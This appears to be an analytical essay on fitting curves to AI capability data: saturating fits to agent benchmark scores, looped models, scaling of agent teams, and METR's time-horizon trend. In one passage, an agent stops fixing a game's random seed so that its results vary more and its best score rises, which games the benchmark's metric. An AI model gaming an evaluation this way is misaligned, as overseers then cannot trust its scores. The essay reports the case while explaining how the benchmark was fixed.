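| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 | 0.12 | 56 | 55 |
| Weibull | 0.404 | 0.15 | 53 | 53 |
| Power law with a ceiling | not tested | 0.12 | 57 | 55 |
| Log-linear | 0.717 | 0.74 | none | 65 |
| Pure power law | not tested | 0.90 | none | 68 |

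Opus 4.8's scores are clearly levelling off. The two curves without a ceiling miss them by a point or more at worst, and their errors form the arch that saturation produces. Among the curves with a ceiling, the power law fits the six scores as well as any S-curve does. The best and worst pooled errors in this group differ by 0.014 points on a 100-point scale, which is far too little to choose between the curves.

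The saturating curves give scores within about three points of each other at 72 hours, but they differ more in how long a particular score would take. A score of 54 would take roughly 30 hours on the power law with a ceiling and roughly 50 on the Hill curve, while the Weibull and log-probit curves never reach it.

GLM-5.1 differs from Opus 4.8, which pooling the errors of all the models hides. The hourly scores aren't enough to tell whether GLM-5.1 is approaching a ceiling, because several curves fit them closely. From hour 2 onwards, a log-linear curve stays within 0.2 points of all six scores. A Hill curve with a ceiling of 66 fits no better, despite its extra parameter, and one with a ceiling of 50 is within about 0.3 points. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.2 is within 0.4 points. The team's full records include the first two hours, which should narrow the range of curves that fit.

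The very high R² values add little support for a particular formula, partly because the measure is the best score *so far*, which can never fall. After averaging over 134 tasks and three runs, the scores are almost bound to form a smooth, rising curve, and R² barely distinguishes one rising formula from another on such a curve. On the six Opus 4.8 scores, the log-linear curve has an R² of 0.97 even though the data reject it.

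Recording only the best score can also reward luck. While developing the benchmark, the team saw one agent stop fixing the random seed in a dungeon game because more variable results gave it a better chance of a high score. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484. The team later changed such tasks to test agents on several hidden seeds.

To check whether agents were building on earlier work, the team tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks with the same 12-hour budget, used either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1, so having more chances at a lucky run can't explain all of the improvement.

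### Why a task might follow a Hill curve

*EdgeBench* argues for the Hill curve using a theory of how agents make progress. In this theory, a task is a network of small pieces of credit, such as one more passed test or one more proved lemma. Each piece the agent unlocks makes certain others easier to get. For example, an agent can start debugging a program once it runs. The chance of unlocking a piece at any moment is proportional to the total help it receives from pieces already unlocked.

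Let x be the unlocked share of the attainable score. If help is spread fairly evenly across the network, the total help reaching locked pieces is proportional to x(1 − x). The first factor is the supply of useful earlier work, and the second is what remains to be gained. Progress is therefore slow at first, fastest when half the score is unlocked, and slow again near the end. If r is the level of difficulty that the agent has reached, then

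dx/dr = γ·x(1 − x),

where γ is a constant. The solution is an ordinary logistic curve in r.

The last step connects difficulty to time. Suppose each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by e^g, and the agent searches at a constant rate. The total search needed to reach r is then proportional to e^(gr) − 1, which gives

r = (1/g)·ln(1 + t/τ),

where τ is another constant. Once t is much larger than τ, r grows in proportion to ln t. The logistic curve in r becomes a logistic curve in ln t, which is a Hill curve with steepness γ/g.

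Keeping the 1 in the formula for r gives x/(1 − x) = c·(1 + t/τ)^(γ/g), with c above zero. The agent must therefore start with a score above zero, because if nothing is unlocked, nothing can help unlock the rest. The fitted equation starts at zero, so it can only be approximate early in a run.

Individual tasks don't have to follow this smooth curve. In one task, scored on only five components, an agent running on GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and 27 of them improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The largest jump came between hours 4 and 5, when a better model of the two merging black holes raised the score from 52.3 to 59.7. A network with only a few large pieces produces long plateaus and sudden jumps like these.

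Averaging many tasks smooths the jumps, but the average follows a single Hill curve only if the tasks have similar half-saturation points and similar steepness. The ByteDance team proves this under explicit conditions, which it acknowledges may not hold. Suppose half the tasks are 90% complete and the other half 10% complete. The average is 50%, where the theory predicts the fastest progress. But x(1 − x) is 0.09 on every task, not the 0.25 it would be at 50%, so the average rises at little more than a third of the predicted speed.

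The 134 tasks range from office work to formal proofs, so they are unlikely to have nearly the same half-saturation point. If they don't, the fitted steepness partly reflects which tasks were chosen, and the average following a Hill curve is weak evidence for the theory. Continuous runs that outperformed separate attempts support the idea that progress builds on itself, but many other theories include that idea too.

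The team suggests testing the curve's shape by finding where it is steepest. On a logarithmic time axis, the Hill and log-probit curves are steepest at 50% of the ceiling, the log-Gompertz curve at 37% and the Weibull curve at 63%. Opus 4.8 reaches the halfway score before two hours under every ceiling in the table above, so the test would depend largely on the earliest scores.

### What newer models changed

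Scores over time can help show whether a newer model has a higher ceiling or a lower half-saturation point. If the curve starts at zero, raising only the ceiling multiplies the score by the same factor at every time, while lowering only the half-saturation point gives a proportional gain that shrinks over time.

At all six times in the table, GPT-5.5 scored 22% to 24% higher than GPT-5.4, and Opus 4.8 scored 65% to 69% higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In both pairs, the better model appears to have a higher ceiling and about the same half-saturation point, although the interruptions may have lowered GPT-5.4's later scores.

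*EdgeBench* instead measures "learning speed", the number of points an agent gains in its first two hours. On 18 tasks where the models made similar first attempts, learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5. In a fit to the leading models, it doubles roughly every three months. Learning speed can rise because newer models approach their ceilings sooner, or only because their ceilings are higher.

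Ceilings also depend on the software around the model. On 42 tasks, the team compared Opus 4.8 with context limits of 1 million and 200,000 tokens. The larger limit added 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. If scores followed a hyperbola with a ceiling of 55 and a half-saturation point of 0.8 hours, and the context limit changed only the half-saturation point, a 5.8-point gap at two hours would shrink to about 2 points at twelve. The larger limit therefore seems to have raised the ceiling as well.

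In another comparison, GPT-5.4 averaged 26.1 points across 14 tasks with the standard set-up and 31.8 when the software made it write down a goal and keep working towards it. GPT-5.5 gained only half a point from the same change. A ceiling fitted to one set-up may not hold for the same model in another.

### More computation inside the model

A model can also spend more computation on an answer without writing more text. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) studied looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token. Adding loops increases computation without adding parameters.

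They trained models with 140 million and 370 million parameters, using an average of 2 to 12 loops, and tested them with up to 24. For T loops at the time of use, they fitted

loss = L∞ + Z·e^(−zT).

This curve is a saturating exponential with a floor at L∞. One model with 140 million parameters, trained with an average of 8 loops, had a loss of 3.28 after one loop, 2.97 after four and 2.95 after eight. The first three extra loops cut the loss by 0.31, and the next four by only 0.02.

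Improvements stopped at around the number of loops used in training, so a developer has to retrain the model to raise the ceiling on performance. Prairie and colleagues found that the floor matched the loss their training formula predicted for μ, the average number of loops in training, and that the decay rate was inversely proportional to μ. After T loops, the gap between the loss and the floor is proportional to e^(−zT/μ), where z is the same for all the models. The half-saturation point is therefore μ·(ln 2)/z. A model trained with twice as many loops has a lower floor but needs twice as many loops to cover half the distance to it.

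The model's design may explain the exponential. In an unstable looped model, the internal state can grow with every loop until training fails. Prairie and colleagues prevent this by making the linear part of each loop shrink the previous state. A purely linear process that does this approaches a fixed point, and its distance from that point falls by at least a constant factor per step. The full model is not linear, so this is only a partial explanation.

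The combined formula's predictions of loss for larger-budget models were off by 0.85% to 1.31% on average. A 1% error is about 0.03 of loss, more than the entire improvement from four loops to eight. When the researchers supplied the measured loss at the training depth, the error fell to 0.1% to 0.17%, small enough to test the shape of the curve. They point out that their models are small, so larger ones may behave differently.

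### More agents at once

Running several agents in parallel adds effort without adding waiting time. Naam argues that this increases AI systems' speed far more than their ability to solve hard problems, and that the gains in ability are logarithmic or weaker. He contrasts these gains with models of self-improving AI. In one, by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers they produce. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 1.4.

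He also cites OpenAI's own research, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A power law fitted to those figures would have an exponent of about 0.1. But two points can't establish a curve, and the available computer chips may have limited the number of experiments.

The form of the curve matters because improvements feed into further improvements. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency needs 20% more research than the last and doubles the number of agents the same hardware can run. If research output grows as the number of agents to the power λ, each doubling of agents multiplies output by 2^λ. Progress accelerates if 2^λ is more than 1.2, so λ must be above 0.26. On a log-linear curve, the percentage increase in output from each doubling of agents keeps shrinking. Once that increase is below 20%, each improvement takes longer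 than the one before. Naam therefore concludes that logarithmic returns are too weak for runaway self-improvement.

Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes measurements of larger teams of agents from the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5. Going from one agent to ten gave the largest gain, and adding more agents helped much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

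The same article reports an estimate by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which is similar to economists' estimates for people. A power law with such an exponent grows much faster than a logarithm, but the estimate does not contradict Naam, because λ describes how fast a team gets through work, and the benchmark score can still saturate.

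Suppose a single agent's score follows a hyperbola with a ceiling of 55 and reaches half that ceiling after 0.8 hours, and a team of N agents works N^0.6 times as fast.

| Agents | Equivalent hours for one agent | Score after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 39.3 |
| 10 | 8 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 32 | 53.7 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 54.7 |
| 10,000 | 502 | 54.9 |

The amount of work done grows as a power law, but each tenfold increase in agents adds fewer points than the last. A team of 10 also catches up with a team of 100, but takes four times as long. This made-up example reproduces the pattern in Anthropic's results, so Ord and Naam could both be right.

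### Whether teams can raise the ceiling

In the example, a larger team of agents reaches the same ceiling sooner. The case for much larger teams is stronger if they can solve problems that one agent could never solve.

Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams of agents scored higher on certain benchmarks than single agents that had plenty of time and resources. The team also completed one task that the single agents did not. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress along the way. AI research is often like this, but the paper tested only a few tasks.

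An experiment at Stanford found the opposite on shorter problems. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, the researchers gave single agents and five kinds of team the same total compute. The single agent almost always matched or beat every team. This result is expected if λ is below 1. In the example above, 10 agents working for two hours use 20 agent-hours but do only 8 hours' worth of work, so a single agent working for 20 hours would score higher.

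Teams did better in the Stanford tests when the input text was badly corrupted, and using a team helped weaker models more than stronger ones. The tests covered only reasoning about text, with four models and two benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about long projects that involve running experiments.

Some work cannot be divided because one step depends on another. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates tasks as networks of steps in which each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. Chai based the networks on two real searches, one for a better way to train a language model and one for a better way to train an image generator. A typical simulated task has 723 steps in 17 layers. Steps take longer in deeper layers, from 1 unit of time in the first layer to 10 in the last.

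With those settings, one agent would need roughly 3,000 units of time to finish every step. The longest chain of dependent steps takes about 94 units, however many agents there are, so a team can work at most about 30 times faster than one agent. A power law with λ = 0.6 would exceed that limit at about 300 agents, so it can't describe much larger teams on this kind of task.

Adding agents can even make results worse. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard tested teams on a game in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the team must agree on the country. The best team size was 16, according to Mreža's Croatian report on the work, *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*. Smaller teams saw too little of the flag, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* adds that teams combining different models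 did better than teams of identical ones, and that clear instructions mattered more than extra agents.

With data only from teams of up to 16, a Hill curve or a power law might have fitted well and wrongly predicted that larger teams would do at least as well. The number 16 is specific to this game, but any forecast beyond the largest team tested carries the same risk.

In the Anthropic results, that was 100 agents. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, but had no run with a smaller team for comparison. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, and that the company had not checked because such runs are expensive. He credited most of the result to the underlying model and less than a tenth to the use of many agents, Understanding AI reports.

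These results come from agents that have only recently learned to work together. Brown said that earlier reasoning models, trained to think alone, were distracted by messages from other agents, and that OpenAI now trains some models in groups. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts should include how quickly technology improves the ability to use more research effort in parallel. If training raised λ from 0.5 to 0.7, a team of 100 agents would do the work of 25 separate agents instead of 10.

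## Fits to progress over time

In the fits so far, researchers measured the input directly, in GPU-hours, attempts or working time. Many forecasts instead plot the best available performance against model release dates. Training compute, spending and data grow over the years and algorithms improve, so the curve shows their combined effect.

Suppose compute grows at a steady rate g, so that C = C₀·e^(gt) after t years. A pure power law in compute, a·C^b, then becomes an exponential in time with growth rate b·g. A log-linear curve becomes a straight line, and a Hill curve becomes a logistic curve whose midpoint is the date when compute reaches K. This is why the usual alternative to a saturating curve over time is an exponential.

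A bend in such a curve can have many causes. If compute growth slows from quadrupling to doubling each year, g halves and the exponential takes twice as long to double, even though performance still depends on compute in the same way. A forecaster who looks only at dates could mistake a slowdown in investment for a ceiling on ability.

The same problem arises when progress speeds up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's index of benchmark performance had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to AI models helping with research. Naam's *The Real World vs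 the Graphs* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

Even the shape of that bend is uncertain. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos generation and no change in the rate of progress. Scores from unreleased models count against that reading. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the scores well.

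### The 50% time horizon

The best-known dispute over curves fitted to AI progress over time concerns METR's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length at which a model has a predicted 50% chance of success, where length is the time a human expert needs. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time an AI agent spends on them. When an agent succeeds, it typically takes several times less time than the expert.

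To estimate a horizon, METR runs a model on many tasks and fits its chance of success, p, to the human time t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

METR's fitted success rate follows a Hill curve that falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the curve's half-saturation point, and β is its steepness. Measuring any half-saturation point well requires enough data on both sides of it, so METR's suite must contain enough tasks shorter than h and enough longer than h.

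METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Unlike a benchmark score, which can't exceed 100%, the horizon has no upper limit, so it can keep growing exponentially for as long as METR can find longer tasks. In 2025, METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against model release date and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (R² = 0.98).

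*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of several leading models. The last column below is derived from those figures.

| Model | Release | Horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

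These figures depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, even though the models were the same. Over a year, the horizon would grow 10-fold at the first rate and 17-fold at the second.

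### A sigmoid with its midpoint in the past

METR's 2025 paper had considered a sigmoid and reported that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, lay far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

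h = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂))),

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. They chose the parameters that minimised the squared error in h. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper.

We can estimate the logistic curve's unstated ceiling because the curve reaches half that value at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the inflection point, had a horizon of roughly two hours on the older task suite, so the ceiling can hardly be above four or five hours.

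Their second model separates the abilities of a base language model from those that developers add by training it to reason at length:

h = γ₁·base·(1 + γ₂·reasoning).

The reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues tried sigmoids, exponentials and splines (curves made of joined polynomial pieces) to describe how the base and reasoning parts grow over time. With sigmoids, the base part has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning part on 6 June 2026.

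The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. An exponential that passes through GPT-5's two-hour time horizon and doubles every seven months reaches six or seven hours by that date. The reasoning part would then be about halfway to its ceiling, so the forecast would level off at roughly twice that time horizon, or somewhat higher if the base part could still grow.

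The date of the second inflection is much less certain than that of the first. It falls more than six months after the last model in the data, and only eight of the 15 models came out in or after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. As in other early fits, a higher ceiling combined with a later midpoint can fit the data almost equally well.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

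Ge and colleagues compare the curves by their mean squared error. They give no unit, but it must be minutes, because if it were hours, a typical error would be five hours, which is longer than the horizon of any model in the data. The last column gives the square root of each value.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | squared error in the horizon | 27 | 5 |
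| METR's exponential | squared error in the log of the horizon | 340 | 18 |
| Two parts, sigmoids | likelihood of the task results | 204 | 14 |
| Two parts, splines | likelihood of the task results | 512 | 23 |
| Two parts, exponentials | likelihood of the task results | 2,875 | 54 |

The single sigmoid has by far the smallest error, but it is also the only curve fitted by minimising the quantity in the table. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. Missing a three-hour horizon by 10% gives a squared error of 324, while doubling GPT-4's true horizon of four minutes gives only 16. If the errors are measured in logarithms, the squared error for GPT-4 is instead about 50 times the larger. METR's exponential has to match the whole rise since 2019, while the sigmoid only has to follow the last few models closely.

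The table also contains a clear sign that it doesn't compare the best version of each curve. If γ₂ is close to zero, the two-part exponential model becomes METR's exponential. A fit that minimised squared error could therefore match or beat that curve's error of 340, yet the reported error is 2,875. For the same reason, the two-part sigmoid model could match the single sigmoid's 27, but its reported error is 204. A fairer test would also fit an ordinary exponential by squared error in minutes and a sigmoid by squared error in logarithms, then compare curves fitted on the same scale.

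The curves also differ in how many parameters are fitted to the 15 horizons. METR's curve has two, the single sigmoid three and the two-part sigmoid six. All the errors are for AI models that Ge and colleagues used in the fit, so the table doesn't measure how well the curves predict new data.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison of errors unfair, say that continued exponential growth is plausible, and describe the plateau as an alternative that deserves consideration. That claim is reasonable given their evidence. But in the abstract they write that the data "does not support exponential growth", which is a stronger claim than the table can justify.

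### What the next models scored

The paper appeared on 9 February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, was about 12 hours, more than twice the highest plausible ceiling for the single sigmoid. The estimate was poor because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee warns that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. The newer task suite had also raised some estimates, so an interval starting at 5 hours does not quite exclude the sigmoid.

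Claude Mythos Preview made the sigmoid much harder to defend. METR estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours", near the limit of what the suite could measure. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, written in May 2026, repeats METR's warning that estimates at that level are noisy. Even if the new suite inflated this estimate by 55%, as it did for GPT-5, the horizon would still be about ten hours on the old scale.

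The seven-month exponential was also too low, predicting less than seven hours at that time. The early results therefore support the faster trend that METR measured from 2024 onwards more than they support METR's original forecast over the plateau.

METR needed longer tasks to extend its measurements, and added them in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents the new evaluations. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week exceeds even the two-part model's plateau, probably around 12 to 15 hours. This is strong evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, though not against a later one.

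The new evaluations also include work that software can't check. METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show lower ability on such work, but a single round of tests can't show whether that ability is rising exponentially or levelling off.

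### Plateaus called too early

Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects that forecasters tend to place the bend at the time of their own analysis.

Alexander gives two other examples. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that the decline in countries with falling birth rates would soon slow, but the rates kept falling at about the same pace. Official forecasts of solar power kept predicting that yearly installations would level off, but they kept growing. He picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts are wrong. The simulations of early logistic fits give a separate reason to expect the error, since they showed that the fitted midpoint tends to land near the present. In the single sigmoid of Ge and colleagues, it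 landed less than six months before the last data point.

Alexander would rather predict a bend from an understanding of the process, as an epidemiologist can do with the size of the susceptible population. When nobody understands the process well enough, he falls back on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend is T years old, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

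s/(T + s).

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes T about seven years. The chance of a change within two years is then 2/9, or 22%, and seven more years is the median forecast. (The formula has no finite average.)

The result depends heavily on the choice of T. Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and METR's data suggest that progress sped up in 2024. If T is two years, the rule gives a 50% chance of a change within the next two years. It also doesn't distinguish between slowing down and speeding up. The rule is a reason not to assume that a bend is imminent, but it provides little support for extrapolating a particular doubling time several years ahead.

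### Benchmarks and real research

In a November 2026 essay, Naam argues that AI models perform far worse on real research tasks than one would expect from extrapolating the exponential time-horizon curve.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. METR's chart puts it at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. To extend the curve to newer models, forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR tested, a five-point gain on this index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports recent growth of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and 16.4 on OpenAI's internal version. At five points per doubling, the 80% horizon would double about every four months.

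Naam calculates 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI from data the companies published about their own work. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The extrapolated curve is 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows the particular field can be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gaps would be about fourfold at Google and threefold at OpenAI. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences that METR itself has described. METR's original tasks had automatic scoring and involved no other agents, and few had penalties for mistakes or required careful use of limited resources.

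A constant gap, however large, is consistent with exponential growth, because dividing every horizon by 33 moves the line down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated curve from June to October.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for tasks in two length ranges, which allow a rough check. The table uses METR's formula and treats the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale.

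| Month | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 1.0 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 0.66 | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. They diverged because β fell, meaning that success now declines more gradually with task length. Models complete many more long tasks but still fail at a fair number of short ones. The 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon when β is 1, and eight times when β is 0.66.

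The 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures because they are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than two hours, but they are still close to Naam's estimate. Which threshold matters depends on the use. A researcher who can check the results and discard failures benefits from a longer 50% horizon, but an organisation that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs reliability well above 80%.

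Changes in the mix of tasks may also affect the trend. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have delegated a different mix of tasks as the models improved. If they delegated harder tasks, the measured horizon would grow more slowly than the models' ability.

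### The spacing of the scale

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, so the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time increases. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the line with a flexible curve shared by all the AI models. In a second version, they also let each task be easier or harder than its human time would suggest.

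The new fits generally predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For an AI model, a 30-minute task is therefore not much harder than a 2-minute one, and going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

This can produce a bend unrelated to saturation. If ability rose steadily, the horizon would rise quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and then slow down. Instead, the measured horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, a period that covers most of the flat stretch, and every three or four months afterwards. On Nguyen and Fithian's scale of difficulty, the speed-up since 2024 would look larger, if anything.

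They do not challenge the exponential growth itself, which they call "entirely empirical", and their calculations do not use release dates. Their work also can't correct every weakness in the data. For 29% of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurements of people completing them.

Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI ability has a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" need such a scale. An exponential in hours is a straight line in the logarithm of hours, and there is no special reason to treat either scale as ability itself. This is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of intelligence. It matters less for forecasting the horizon, because METR can check whether models complete week-long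 tasks by a given date without defining a unit of ability.

### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Ge and colleagues also propose that growth has looked exponential so far because several technologies each follow an S-curve and their effects multiply. When one technology slows down, another is still growing quickly. Alexander describes the same pattern in the airspeed record, where propeller aircraft reached their limit and jets took over.

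They prove a result for k sigmoids with the same shape and evenly spaced midpoints, α apart:

f(x) = ∏ 1/(1 + e^(−(x − iα))), for i from 1 to k.

Here x is time. Long before its midpoint, each sigmoid grows in proportion to e^x, so the product of k sigmoids grows as e^(kx). Each sigmoid stops contributing soon after its midpoint, so the growth rate drops from k to k − 1, then to k − 2, and reaches zero after the last one. A fixed set of technologies that all start growing together therefore produces a gradual slowdown, and Ge and colleagues note that the exponential's base shrinks as this happens.

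Steady exponential growth requires new technologies to keep arriving. Suppose each one multiplies the time horizon by 1 + 7σ, where σ is a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1 over time, so the horizon eventually grows eightfold. Each σ takes 21 months to go from 10% to 90%, and a new one reaches its midpoint every 21 months. Eightfold growth is three doublings, so the horizon doubles every seven months on average. The doubling time stays between about six and eight months, so the growth would look like a straight line on METR's chart.

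Suppose a forecaster makes a prediction when the latest of these technologies is at its midpoint. The next one has so far raised the horizon by only 9%, which is too little to detect, given that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered a factor of 13. The forecaster therefore can't tell from past data whether the horizon will grow 1.8-fold over the next 21 months, as it will if no new technology follows, or eightfold, as it will if they keep arriving on schedule.

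Fitting a sigmoid to these horizons could at best estimate the ceiling of the technologies already in use. A sigmoid has no parameter for when the next technology will arrive or how large its effect will be. An exponential has no such parameter either, and anyone who extrapolates one implicitly assumes that new technologies will keep arriving as regularly as before.

Ge and colleagues conclude that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and that forecasters can judge this only from knowledge of the field. Alexander likewise thinks an engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and an economist could have judged whether any country would pay for something faster, but neither could have done so by fitting a curve to the speeds of propeller aircraft.
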